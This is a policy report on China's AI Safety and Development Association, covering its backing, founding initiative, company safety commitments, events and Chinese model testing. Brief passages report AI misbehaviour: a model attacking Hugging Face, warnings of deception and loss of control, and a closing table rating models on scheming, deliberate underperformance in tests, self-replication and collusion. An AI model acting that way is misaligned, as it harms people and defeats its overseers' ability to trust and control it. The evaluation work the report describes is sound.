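Scholars also lecture to the leadership at regular study sessions of the Politburo, the Party's group of 24 top officials. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, was the invited expert at the April 2025 session on AI, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on the 2025 World AI Conference. His university does not belong to CnAISDA, which had launched two months earlier, so the leadership was also listening to experts from outside the association.

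The state also influences the scholars. University presidents are generally Party officials, so universities choose research priorities that fit national goals. Yao's warning in Shanghai suggests that scholars can speak fairly freely about extinction. They are probably less free to argue that China should slow its AI industry, because the government they advise considers economic growth more urgent.

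### Why the address is at Tsinghua

The simplest explanation for the association's Tsinghua address is that its organisers work there. Xue's institute co-organised the Paris launch and published the official account of it. Xue, Yao and Fu had run dialogues with foreign scientists and diplomats for years, so Tsinghua had the contacts and event staff that a new network needed.

The university's history also suits the role. It began with American educational influence, has kept close ties with foreign universities, and is China's leading university for science and engineering. Many of its graduates hold government posts.

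The other members may also have found Tsinghua easier to accept as host than an MIIT body or a city's laboratory, because Tsinghua's supervisor, the Ministry of Education, is not a main regulator of AI. But nobody involved has given this reason, and Tsinghua's influence would be enough to explain the choice.

Singer and colleagues thought the Tsinghua figures might form part of a secretariat if the association ever created one. Tsinghua's units were still doing much of the organising in July 2026. Their co-host that month was the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, a think tank belonging to the state's foreign-language publishing group, whose job is to explain China to foreign audiences.

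### Staff, budget and legal status

Researchers found no staff or budget for the association in 2025, and the organisers have announced none since. In July 2026 they described it as a "collaborative network" and a "platform for dialogue and cooperation", with the same eight founders. They did not say who would pay for the research they promised.

The association's legal status is also unclear. In February 2025, DigiChina saw no clear sign that it was a formal government office. It may not be an association in the legal sense either. Chinese law normally requires an association to register with the civil affairs authorities, often with a government department as its sponsor. Neither the organisers nor outside researchers have reported a registration, and the Chinese name uses the word for "network", which does not imply that the group is registered.

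As an unregistered network, CnAISDA cannot easily hire people, hold money or sign a contract in its own name. If a foreign institute wanted to test a model jointly with CnAISDA, it would probably have to sign the agreement with Tsinghua, CAICT or Shanghai AI Lab, and that member would then be responsible for the data and the results.

The arrangement also lets members use the association's name when it helps them, as with the company commitments of July 2025. According to their text, the association's members launched the commitments but CAICT leads the work. CAICT's own alliance had written the original version seven months earlier, and the association gave this existing project a national label and an international audience.

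Other Chinese alliances have been clearer about who runs them. In December 2025, 17 universities and eight companies and research institutions inaugurated an alliance for open-source AI in Guangzhou. Its founders named the Ministry of Education's department of science, technology and informatization as its guiding authority and put the secretariat at Tsinghua (Zou, 2025, *New AI alliance to foster open-source tech network*, China Daily). CnAISDA has named neither a guiding department nor a secretariat. Tsinghua and Peking University belong to both bodies, so CnAISDA's organisers probably knew how to set up a more formal structure.

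### Who has confirmed the government's support?

The association's own circle was the first to say that it had government support. Fu wrote in the *South China Morning Post* on 12 February 2025 that it was "established with government support". The same day, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance reported that the members had set it up "under the support of the Chinese government". Neither named a ministry. Fu, a former vice minister, is unlikely to have made the claim in public if it were false, and Singer and colleagues found it credible. But no serving official repeated it in public for more than five months.

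On 26 July 2025, Huo Fupeng said that several institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government". He was speaking at a session on AI development and safety that the association hosted at the World AI Conference. Huo directs the Center for Innovation-Driven Development, which belongs to the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning ministry. Concordia AI called his statement the first public confirmation by an official that the government backed the association. Shanghai's executive vice mayor, Wu Wei, opened the session.

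Huo's position affects how much weight to give his statements. His centre is a research and support body under the NDRC, not one of its policymaking departments. Its main task is to support research and carry out major projects on innovation and the digital economy, according to a December 2025 news item on Webull, a brokerage's website, which cited the NDRC. Still, the government trusts him to explain its AI policy. In August 2025 he presented the "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through the economy at a press briefing with Zhang Kailin, the deputy director of an NDRC policy department. Xinhua's *China aims for AI application breakthroughs in key sectors* (2025) reported that Huo called the next one to two years a "critical window" for putting AI to use. By the end of the year he also chaired the company that manages a national venture capital fund.

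No published document names the NDRC, or any other ministry, as the association's sponsor. Singer and colleagues suggested the NDRC as a possible sponsor in June, before Huo spoke, because it had recently gained a larger role in AI governance, which the Cyberspace Administration, MIIT and the Ministry of Science and Technology had mostly shaped until then. Huo's appearance fits that suggestion, but he said that "the government" supported the association, not that the NDRC did. An official who promotes AI across the economy would also be a natural guest at a session on "development and safety" even if the NDRC were not the sponsor.

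Huo's statement makes it very unlikely that a group of academics called themselves China's AI safety institute without permission. The government knew about the association, approved of it and let it speak for China to foreign institutes. Foreign officials can therefore treat an invitation from CnAISDA as acceptable to the Chinese state.

The phrase leaves the extent of the support unclear. It could mean an annual grant, or just that officials agreed to let the founders go ahead. It does not oblige a ministry to read the association's advice, and it gives the association no claim on the companies that build China's models. In July 2026 the organisers said that universities, research institutions and think tanks had started the association and that it represented China, but they did not mention government support. They may have left it out because the point no longer needed proving, but they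 had still not told the public which part of the government they answered to.

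## What does its founding initiative propose?

At its launch in Paris, the association presented an "Initiative on Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development", which has six short points in English and Chinese. It covers cooperation between countries and does not address rules within China. MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* (2025), a trade news report published the next day, described the association as "semi-governmental". But the "we" in the text refers to the association, and no government signed the initiative.

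The founding initiative takes much of its wording from the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议* (Global AI Governance Initiative) of 2023. The opening line about a new area of human development and the reference to terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal gangs come almost word for word from that document. The ministry also told countries that supply AI abroad to respect their customers' sovereignty, and it opposed using AI to interfere in other countries' affairs. The association kept only a brief mention of international law and national legal systems. It also named catastrophic and existential risks, where the ministry had warned of unpredictable ones.

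### The six points in English and Chinese

Singer and colleagues printed both versions. The two have the same structure, but in several places the proposal is stronger in one language than in the other.

1. An inclusive global framework. The United Nations would be the central place for consultation, while AI safety institutes would hold dialogues on shared risks and exchange good practice. In English, the aim is for the world to keep "abreast of" the most advanced systems and to be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. In Chinese, the world should "fully understand" the most advanced systems that may exist and have "the means" to curb the distribution and operation of dangerous ones.
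2. Cooperation against misuse. Countries would act together against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists and organised criminals. The English also mentions the manipulation of public opinion. The Chinese does not, although the ministry used the phrase in 2023.
3. Prevention of major risks. Scientists and governments would seek agreement on risks and on "red lines", meaning limits that AI must not cross, and countries would spend more on safety research. In English, they would also "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese verb is *yujing* (预警), to give early warning, with no word for "threshold".
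4. Transparent and accountable cooperation. Research bodies, companies and governments would share information on safety standards, regulation and technology. The two versions agree closely here.
5. Technical safeguards. Governments would support international networks for safety research and a global panel of experts to identify and assess risks. In Chinese the panel's job also includes testing.
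6. Help for developing countries. The leading AI countries would help others with infrastructure, policy and platforms for testing the safety of AI. The Chinese describes these platforms as jointly built.

The absence of "thresholds" from point 3 matters most. A threshold is a level set in advance, such as a score on a test of whether a model can help design a biological weapon. Once a model reaches it, outsiders can see that a warning is due. Without one, each government decides for itself when a system is dangerous enough to warn the others about.

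The association has not explained the difference, which may simply be loose translation. It does not look like a plan to sound stricter abroad, because the Chinese version is stronger in points 1 and 5. One change in the introduction does match the association's name, which puts development first in Chinese. Where the English version refers to countries' willingness to cooperate on "AI safety and governance", the Chinese refers to AI development and safety governance.

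### Would it bind anyone?

A binding regime needs an obligation, a way to verify that countries meet it, and a consequence for those that do not. Nuclear weapons control has all three. Most states have promised by treaty not to acquire them, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material, and the agency can report violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

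| Point | Obligation | Verification | Consequence for breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Global framework | None, only a shared aim | Knowledge of the most advanced systems, with no method for getting it | "Means" to curb dangerous models, with nobody named to use them |
| 2. Misuse | Support for joint action | None | None |
| 3. Major risks | Encouragement to spend more on safety research | Early warning; thresholds in English only | None |
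| 4. Transparent cooperation | Encouragement to share information | Voluntary sharing, with no right of access | None |
| 5. Technical safeguards | A call on governments to cooperate | An expert panel, with testing in the Chinese version | None |
| 6. Developing countries | A request to leading AI countries | Shared testing platforms, open to those who want them | None |

No point passes the whole test. Point 1 comes closest, because a world that understood the most advanced systems and could stop dangerous ones would have solved much of the problem. But the association did not say who would collect the information, who would judge a model dangerous, or whether a government could refuse to stop one. Point 6 is the only one directed at China in particular, as one of the leading AI countries, and even there the verb is only "urge".

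Foreign governments cannot use the initiative to hold China to anything, and a group of research institutions could not have bound governments. The Bletchley Declaration is not binding either, although ministers agreed to it. The initiative can still be useful as a list of subjects that Chinese experts may discuss abroad with official approval. These include red lines, on which the scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety had already issued statements.

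### The United Nations and the safety institutes

In point 1, the association proposes that the UN handle political work and the safety institutes handle technical exchange. Chinese diplomats have traditionally preferred the UN for such questions, so Singer and colleagues interpret the institutes' role as a sign that China was willing to work outside it. The UN is an attractive venue for China. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on AI capacity building by consensus, with the support of more than 140 countries. The institutes have more technical expertise, but China was outside their network. Under the association's plan, China would have a say in both.

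The association put disinformation on its list of international risks and kept the UN at the centre for every kind of risk. At the launch, Duncan Cass-Beggs instead divided the work by type of risk. He said that preventing loss of control depended less on the UN than on a few leading countries. According to Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, he left deepfakes and misinformation mostly to each country's own laws.

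The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, gives some support to Cass-Beggs's doubts about the UN. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection for the US-based Asia Society, reports that most of the non-governmental groups that sent in views ranked safety first, while governments gave priority to capacity building. A UN forum therefore seems more likely to make progress on point 6 than on point 3. The initiative also has no procedure for the institutes, which might detect a dangerous model, to warn the governments that would have to act.

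### Fu Ying's article

The day after the launch, Fu Ying gave a fuller account of Chinese thinking in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025), published in the *South China Morning Post*. She described three levels of concern. The first is the everyday use of AI in fields such as finance, health care and city management, where the government tries to balance innovation against risk. The second is future risk, and here she cited China's signing of the Bletchley Declaration. The third is geopolitical interference, by which she meant American efforts to block China's technological progress.

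She recalled a 2019 discussion in Beijing with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. She had told Kissinger that people could probably keep AI under control if the United States and China worked together with the rest of humanity, but that the machines were more likely to win if countries used advanced AI against each other. She also argued that the safest path would combine America's lead in AI research with China's lead in applying it, though she noted that many people saw no prospect of this.

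Fu had made most of these points on a panel in Paris, and her research centre published a record of her remarks in both languages, Tsinghua CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025). The record differs from the article on one important point. In the article, China follows international discussion of the risks of "generative AI", a term that covers ordinary chatbots, while in the record it follows discussion of the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most tasks. The record's wording is much closer to the association's concern with existential risk.

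### The dispute with Bengio over open models

The panel also included Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*. Fu thanked him for the "very, very long" document and said she had not finished the roughly 400-page Chinese translation, according to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*. They then disagreed about open-source AI. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, while most American technology giants do not.

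Fu said openness makes flaws easier to find and repair, and suits a Chinese belief in developing technology for the benefit of the people. She found the secrecy of some large companies more worrying. Bengio answered that criminals could misuse open models, but conceded that safety problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek's open model than in ChatGPT, whose code OpenAI does not share.

The two agreed that openness exposes flaws and carries risks, but disagreed about how much the loss of control over a published model matters. The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for all users at once or cut off a user who abuses it, while the developer of an open model cannot recall downloaded copies, and users can strip out the safeguards. Fu's argument is therefore stronger for ordinary security flaws than for dangerous abilities, because finding a dangerous ability does not stop people who have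 the model from exploiting it.

Some Chinese scholars share Bengio's concern. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, has warned that dangerous biological materials could become easier to obtain if users remove a model's safety features, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. Fu's side also gained an example in 2026, when an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The defenders turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, because an American closed model had refused to help. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course, "selective openness", so that safe openness remains possible as models become more capable and harder to govern.

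The initiative is in tension with Fu's defence of open source. Under the Chinese version of point 1, the world should have the means to curb the distribution of dangerous models, and a developer who publishes a model gives up most of those means. Fu did not address this, but in the Chinese record of her remarks she qualified her defence by opening it with the words "at the present stage" (现阶段). Neither the centre's English translation nor the newspaper article includes the phrase.

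By July 2026 the Chinese government was reportedly considering limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models, although the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin and colleagues that nobody had pressed them to close their models. Support for openness continued in public, and that November the World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration of China organises, issued a global initiative on open AI at its summit in Wuzhen. The initiative groups 18 proposals for action under development, safety, governance and shared benefit, according to *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会成果丰硕* (夏, 2026) in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*.

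### The World Internet Conference proposal

A year earlier, the same conference had published a more demanding plan for managing dangerous AI, released at Wuzhen on 8 November 2025 (China Daily, 2025). Zeng Yi led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) lists contributors from six of the association's eight members, all except CCID and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Employees of three companies outside the association, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the AI developer MiniMax, also took part.

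Its experts wanted countries to agree on which uncontrollable risks threaten human survival, and to jointly restrict the use of AI in work on missiles and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They proposed a cross-border early warning system with shared testing tools and platforms. They also proposed emergency protocols under which countries would suspend risky experiments and stop deploying a model once they had identified a catastrophic risk. Like the association, they put the UN at the centre, and they complained that only a small group of countries took part in joint testing of frontier models.

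This goes well beyond the Paris text. Joint restrictions would be an obligation if governments accepted them, and shared testing would give countries some way to check on each other. But there is still no penalty for breaking the rules. An emergency stop responds to a dangerous system whether or not anyone has broken a rule, and it does not punish a country that hides one. Zeng and colleagues did study stronger arrangements, including the IAEA's inspections, which they saw as a guide to "credible compliance mechanisms" for AI, and the World Trade Organization's binding settlement of disputes.

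An emergency stop would also require each government to have the legal power to halt a company's work. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in 2025 that China's State Council should receive that power, but he acknowledged that Chinese lawyers disagreed about whether China needed a general AI law.

Concordia AI thought the proposal might influence the Cyberspace Administration, given the agency's ties to the conference. It also noted that the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety. In March 2026 Zeng said the next report would examine where countries agree and disagree about AI risks and how well existing rules can adapt (World Internet Conference, 2026). The conference released the report that November, with a title about understanding and jointly governing risks. This focus is closer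 to the scientific consensus in the association's third point than to a plan for enforcement.

### A standard modelled on the atomic agency

The founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization drew most of the attention at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2026. Alvin Wang Graylin, an Asia Society contributor, also met several people there who supported an international standard for safety evaluation, modeled on the IAEA and possibly linked to the UN. They brought up the idea themselves, and he called it the most concrete opening for multilateral cooperation that he found.

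This is thin evidence, because Graylin did not name these people or describe their positions, so it is impossible to tell whether any of them spoke for the government or belonged to CnAISDA. A standard could also settle how to test a model, but the IAEA's strength comes from inspectors with a right of access. Graylin did not report that anyone offered foreign inspectors access to Chinese laboratories.

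He found a more modest and practical plan at a session on cooperation over AGI. Its supporters argued that countries do not need the same laws if they can agree on how to classify and report incidents, and on the thresholds for treating them as urgent. Their precedent was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules to prevent clashes between their navies while remaining adversaries. If countries recognised each other's test results, they would have a reason to follow the common procedure, because a model that failed could lose access to foreign markets even without a treaty on penalties.

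Graylin's contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. People close to China's regulators told him that in practice "safety" meant security and control of information, and he expected proposals about loss of control over AI to make little progress there. Joint work against the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for biological or chemical weapons seemed more promising to him. A testing standard negotiated on those terms might cover such misuse but leave out loss of control.

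## What has it done since its launch?

CnAISDA's public record is short. Between its launch in February 2025 and early December 2026, it hosted three events and put its name to two documents. Some of its experts also joined a meeting that Tsinghua hosted.

| Date | What happened | The association's part | Kind of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2025 | DigiChina draws attention to the association and its English website | Owner of the website | Publishing |
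| 11 February 2025 | Launch event in Paris | Host; presents its founding initiative | Convening, publishing |
| 26 July 2025 | Plenary session at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai | Host; members launch safety commitments for companies | Convening, publishing |
| 6 March 2026 | The Safe AI Forum, a foreign nonprofit, visits Tsinghua | Some of its experts attend | Taking part |
| 18 July 2026 | Closed-door meeting on testing and standards at WAIC | Organiser | Convening |

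There is no public record of an event or publication in its name after 18 July 2026. The association also does not appear in the headlines of Concordia AI's newsletter between May and October 2026. This is weak evidence, since each headline covers only a few of the items in an issue. But there was plenty to report in those months, including a new version of the national AI Safety Governance Framework and talks on AI between China and the United States.

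The list leaves out what the association's experts did under other names, which was often more than they did under its own. In the week of the association's 2025 plenary, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying signed the "Shanghai Consensus" at the fourth meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The statement warned that future systems might deceive people and escape their control, and called for red lines that other countries could verify. Two Tsinghua centres also co-hosted a workshop that week on early warning and crisis coordination. The list may also leave out private contacts between the association and foreign institutes.

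### The Shanghai plenary of July 2025

In 2025 the association hosted the plenary on "development and safety" at WAIC, China's main annual AI event. It was one of the conference's three top-level sessions, alongside a main forum and another plenary. According to Concordia AI, no previous main forum or plenary at WAIC had focused explicitly on AI safety. The plenary was also the association's first major publicised activity since Paris, more than five months earlier.

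The session lasted three hours and had a much stronger speaker list than the launch. Four Turing Award winners took part: Yao, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and David Patterson. More than 20 other experts joined them, as 汪 (2025) reported for the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The association's panels covered how to check whether countries keep an AI agreement, and the risks of large numbers of AI agents acting at once. According to AI Frontiers, many people in the audience were probably hearing these ideas for the first time.

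The officials who spoke were less prominent than the scientists. Wu Wei, Shanghai's executive vice mayor, called for a global consensus on AI safety. Huo Fupeng of the NDRC's innovation centre confirmed the government's support for the association and asked for international work on safety research and standards. The other plenary, on scientific frontiers, had a more senior central government official than Huo among its speakers, a vice minister of science and technology. Shanghai AI Lab, a member of the association, helped to organise that plenary in its own name.

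Concordia AI singled out the speech by CAICT president Yu Xiaohui, who called rapid progress in AI a "double-edged sword" and warned that people could misuse advanced systems in critical areas such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Yao and other scientists had issued similar warnings for years. Yu's warning carried a different weight because he runs a ministry think tank that tests models, helps write standards and advises policymakers.

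### The seven commitments

Yu also led the release of the session's main product, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. It is a list of promises by companies to regulate themselves:

1. Set up a safety team with a named leader, define "realistic" limits for risk, and manage risk from development through to use, including when releasing open-source models.
2. Test models before each release or update, using red teams, which are testers who play the part of attackers. For large models, they should concentrate on general reasoning and on uses such as health care, finance and law.
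3. Protect training data from tampering, and encrypt and control access to business and user data.
4. Monitor hardware and software, simulate attacks on them, and prepare an emergency response.
5. Tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it may carry.
6. Research frontier safety, and assess and prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk situations.
7. Take part in international discussions of AI safety, share good practice, and help to spread AI skills.

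The companies do not promise to hold back a model that fails a test. Each company sets its own risk limits, and the framework does not define a "high-risk" situation. Yu gave examples of dangerous weapons the same afternoon, but they are not in the document.

The Seoul commitments, which mostly Western companies signed at the AI summit of May 2024, are stronger than the Chinese version on red lines. They centre on these and on the steps a company will take once a model reaches one. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found some identical language in the first Chinese version and concluded that Seoul had probably inspired it. He suggested that Chinese drafters left out red lines because red lines could look too restrictive while the government was trying to show that it welcomed AI. The Chinese version goes further than Seoul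 on data, infrastructure and open-source models.

### What changed from December 2024

The first version was the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which had six points. The later version kept the first five the same in substance, changed the sixth, and added a seventh on international cooperation.

Concordia AI read the new sixth point as putting slightly more emphasis on frontier safety, because companies now promise to prevent risks as well as research them. But in December 2024 the signatories had also promised to look for bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other machines). That was the closest the commitments came to addressing loss of control. The July version does not mention agents, robots or uncontrollable elements, and the only specific danger in its sixth point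 is misuse by people. CAICT has not explained the change, but may just have wanted a shorter and more general text.

The introduction also changed. In the first version, the "we" who launched the commitments were the companies that signed them. In the July version, the members of CnAISDA launched them, although the commitments are about companies and no company belongs to the association. The Chinese introduction describes self-discipline as a way to win the trust of "society", while the English version refers to the trust of "the international community". The seventh point and the association's name also suit that foreign audience.

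### Who signed, and did DeepSeek drop out?

Seventeen companies signed in December 2024. They included most of China's leading model developers:

- the large technology companies Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine
- the AI start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI
- the older AI companies iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii and Fourth Paradigm
- Ant Group, the security company 360, China Mobile, and China Telecom's AI company

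By the time of the plenary, a new website run by CAICT and its industry alliance listed five more companies, bringing the total to 22: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. None of the five is a leading developer of frontier models. Moonshot AI, the start-up behind the Kimi models, was not among the 22.

Sources conflict on whether DeepSeek took part in the second round of commitments. Concordia AI described the five newcomers as joining the original 17, which included DeepSeek. But AI Frontiers reported in October 2025 that DeepSeek and some other important companies were "conspicuously absent" from the second round.

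The two accounts probably concern different documents. DeepSeek certainly signed the first version. One English translation calls it "Beijing DeepQuest AI", but Singer confirmed its signature a month later, and nobody has reported that it withdrew. The July framework, as CAICT published it, has no list of signatories, so it names neither DeepSeek nor any other company. CAICT promised only to work with the signatory companies to carry it out.

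Most likely, DeepSeek is still a signatory of the December commitments, and there is no public proof that it accepted the two points that changed in July. The same is true of the other 16 original signatories. The association can fairly say that most of China's leading developers have made safety promises, but it cannot yet show that they made them to the association or agreed to the new wording on frontier risks.

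### The 43 practices

CAICT followed up on these promises by asking the first signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used to test models. According to Concordia AI, CAICT also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and pointed to the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic as examples.

The result, published on the new website in July, was a set of brief summaries of 43 common practices covering the original six commitments. Concordia AI found them fairly generic, with little detail on what any one company does. An outsider could learn what Chinese companies generally regard as good practice, but not whether a particular company had tested whether a particular model could help with biological weapons. CAICT has said it will also use testing and verification to implement the framework, which would be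 a better check than summaries.

Western companies have not set a high standard. AI Frontiers described compliance with the Seoul commitments as patchy worldwide and said none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them.

### Absent from the summit in India

The AI Impact Summit, held in India in February 2026, was the successor to the Paris summit where the association launched. It was an obvious place for the association to appear again, since more than 100 countries, regions and international organisations sent representatives. Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke for China.

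Experts from Tsinghua also went, but under their own institute's name. Liang Zheng, a vice dean of the Institute for AI International Governance, was the Chinese expert in a working group on resilience, innovation and efficiency, and made detailed recommendations on the summit's final documents. His colleague Wang Jingyu travelled with the Chinese delegation and attended a "Frontier AI Safety Science Dialogue", an official side event that the Brookings Institution co-hosted. The institute's report on the summit, I-AIIG (2026), does not mention CnAISDA, although the institute had helped organise the association's launch.

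Somebody may have used the association's name at a smaller meeting in India. Still, the Chinese side had little need for the association there. The ministry could send a vice minister and a Tsinghua scholar, and the scholar could join a safety discussion with foreign researchers without its help.

The association did have a minor role two weeks later, on 6 March, when its experts and CAICT staff attended a meeting at Tsinghua with the Safe AI Forum, which helps to run the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The visitors presented research on international agreements against extreme AI risks and on checking whether countries comply. According to I-AIIG (2026), the Chinese speakers came from Tsinghua and CAICT. Its account does not name the association's experts or describe anything they said.

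### The closed-door meeting of July 2026

On 18 July 2026 the association held an evening meeting during WAIC called "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure", the first event of its own in almost a year. The Tsinghua units of Xue Lan, Yao and Fu Ying co-hosted it with the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies. Participants discussed how to test frontier models, how countries might recognise each other's safety standards, and how to cooperate across borders.

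More than 70 people came from universities, think tanks, companies and research institutions in China and abroad. They included delegates from the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science and technology officials from foreign embassies. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance did not name the foreign organisations that took part, so its account does not show whether any foreign guests came from a safety institute.

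Yao opened the meeting by dividing the risks of frontier AI into three categories: misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion". The published summary has no definitions, but the second probably refers to systems that work on their own for long periods and drift beyond human control, and the third to people losing the ability to think for themselves as they rely more on AI. Two of the three categories therefore concern unintended harm, whereas the previous year's commitments had narrowed to misuse.

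The talks were more technical than those in Paris. Yao described the Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and on automating the evaluation of frontier AI. Automation matters because new models appear faster than human testers can examine them. Xu Wei, the deputy director of Yao's institute, went into more detail on benchmarks, and Xue Lan spoke about assessing countries' AI capabilities.

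Xu Jia, a researcher at Shanghai AI Lab, presented a Safety Capability Maturity Model. Engineers have used maturity models since the late 1980s, when Carnegie Mellon University developed one to judge the US military's software suppliers. An assessor usually places an organisation on a series of levels, from improvised work to measured and constantly improving work. A benchmark measures how an AI system behaves, so a company with careful procedures but an unsafe AI system could do well on a maturity assessment and badly on a benchmark.

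A common scale like this could help with the mutual recognition that participants discussed, because a foreign regulator could accept a Chinese rating without repeating the whole assessment. The organisers did not publish the model's levels or a joint statement, or say whether any company had been assessed. In the open discussion, participants also discussed the "positioning and role" of AI safety research institutions, a subject on which the association had left much unsettled.

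### Convening, publishing, testing and rule-making

Nearly all of the association's own activity has been organizing events. It is good at attracting people, as the 2025 speakers and 2026 embassy officials show, but it has held only three events in 22 months. Two of them took place during a conference that had already brought the guests to Shanghai.

The association has published its founding initiative, the commitments and a small website, but no research paper, test report or technical guide under its own name. By comparison, CAICT's industry alliance published 13 research reports and 58 technical specifications in 2025 alone, according to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026), a summary by a European project that follows Chinese standards. The alliance has 1,439 member organisations and covers a much wider subject. But it also works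 on AI safety, and in February 2026 it presented the second version of its AI safety benchmark under its own name, not the association's. Wei Kai, one of the association's leading experts, gave the alliance's annual report.

CnAISDA has made no rules. The closest thing is the safety commitments, which are voluntary. Chinese regulators could still build on them, as they have on earlier industry promises. In 2019 and 2020, working groups of the same alliance, led by CAICT officials, made recommendations and drew up a self-discipline pledge, which Singer describes as a foundation for China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If regulators made the safety commitments binding, CAICT would have the best claim to credit, since it wrote the first version before the association existed.

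CnAISDA has no record of testing either. In July 2026 Yao reported new tests, but he presented them as the work of his team at Tsinghua.

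## Who tests advanced AI models in China?

Several Chinese institutions test advanced AI models, but CnAISDA itself does not. Two of its members, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, run regular testing programmes. Researchers at two others, Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, have studied how models behave in simulated crises. Zeng Yi's Beijing institute and Concordia AI, which are not members, also test models. When CnAISDA launched, Concordia AI listed the association's ability to test models as one of the critical open questions. Since then, members have published their tests under their own names rather than the association's.

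None of this testing is compulsory. The only test a company must pass before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public is a security assessment under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which covers different dangers.

### The compulsory security assessment

The 2023 regulation on generative AI requires the assessment for public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people, which includes any general-purpose chatbot. A company that uses a model only for research or internally does not need one. The provider does the assessment itself or hires an outside body to do it, then submits the results to the CAC, which can keep the service off the market.

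The testing method comes from a standard that TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published in February 2024 and later turned into a national standard. The provider writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk and draws at least 1,000 of them at random. At least 90 percent of the chatbot's answers must be acceptable. The provider must also check that the chatbot refuses forbidden questions and answers harmless ones.

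According to IAPS, the tests cover bias, privacy breaches and political control over the chatbot's output. An early draft of the standard also mentioned long-term risks, such as AI systems that deceive people or help produce biological weapons, but the first draft of the national version did not. Regulators' priorities had changed little by July 2026, according to Graylin and colleagues.

A 90 percent pass mark allows up to 100 unacceptable answers in a thousand. That margin makes some sense for content rules, because one bad answer usually does limited damage, but less for dangerous abilities, where one correct answer about a pathogen could cause serious harm. A model could therefore pass the assessment easily and still help an attacker.

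China's rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming, according to Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law. In an interview that ChinAI quoted, she said the rules depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". Institutions choose whether to test for catastrophic risk.

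### Shanghai AI Lab's warning lines

Shanghai AI Lab has the most developed programme of this kind. In July 2025 it published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, built around two sorts of limit. A red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line gives early warning that a model is approaching one. To place a model, testers consider where people will use it, who might misuse it and what it can do. They then assign it to one of three zones:

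- Green: the risk is manageable, and routine use with monitoring is acceptable.
- Yellow: the developer should strengthen the safeguards and control the release.
- Red: the developer should suspend development or release until it has reduced the risk.

The laboratory then applied the method to 18 models. Eight came from the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, and ten from American and European developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives the results for seven areas of risk.

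| Risk area | What the researchers measured | Result, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into test servers; turning a software flaw into a working attack | All models green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to pursue the set goal while secretly pursuing another | All models green |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
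| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models | Most yellow |
| Biology and chemistry | Solving laboratory problems; hazardous knowledge; refusing dangerous requests | Yellow not ruled out for most |
| Collusion | Groups of AI agents cooperating in fraud | No zone assigned |

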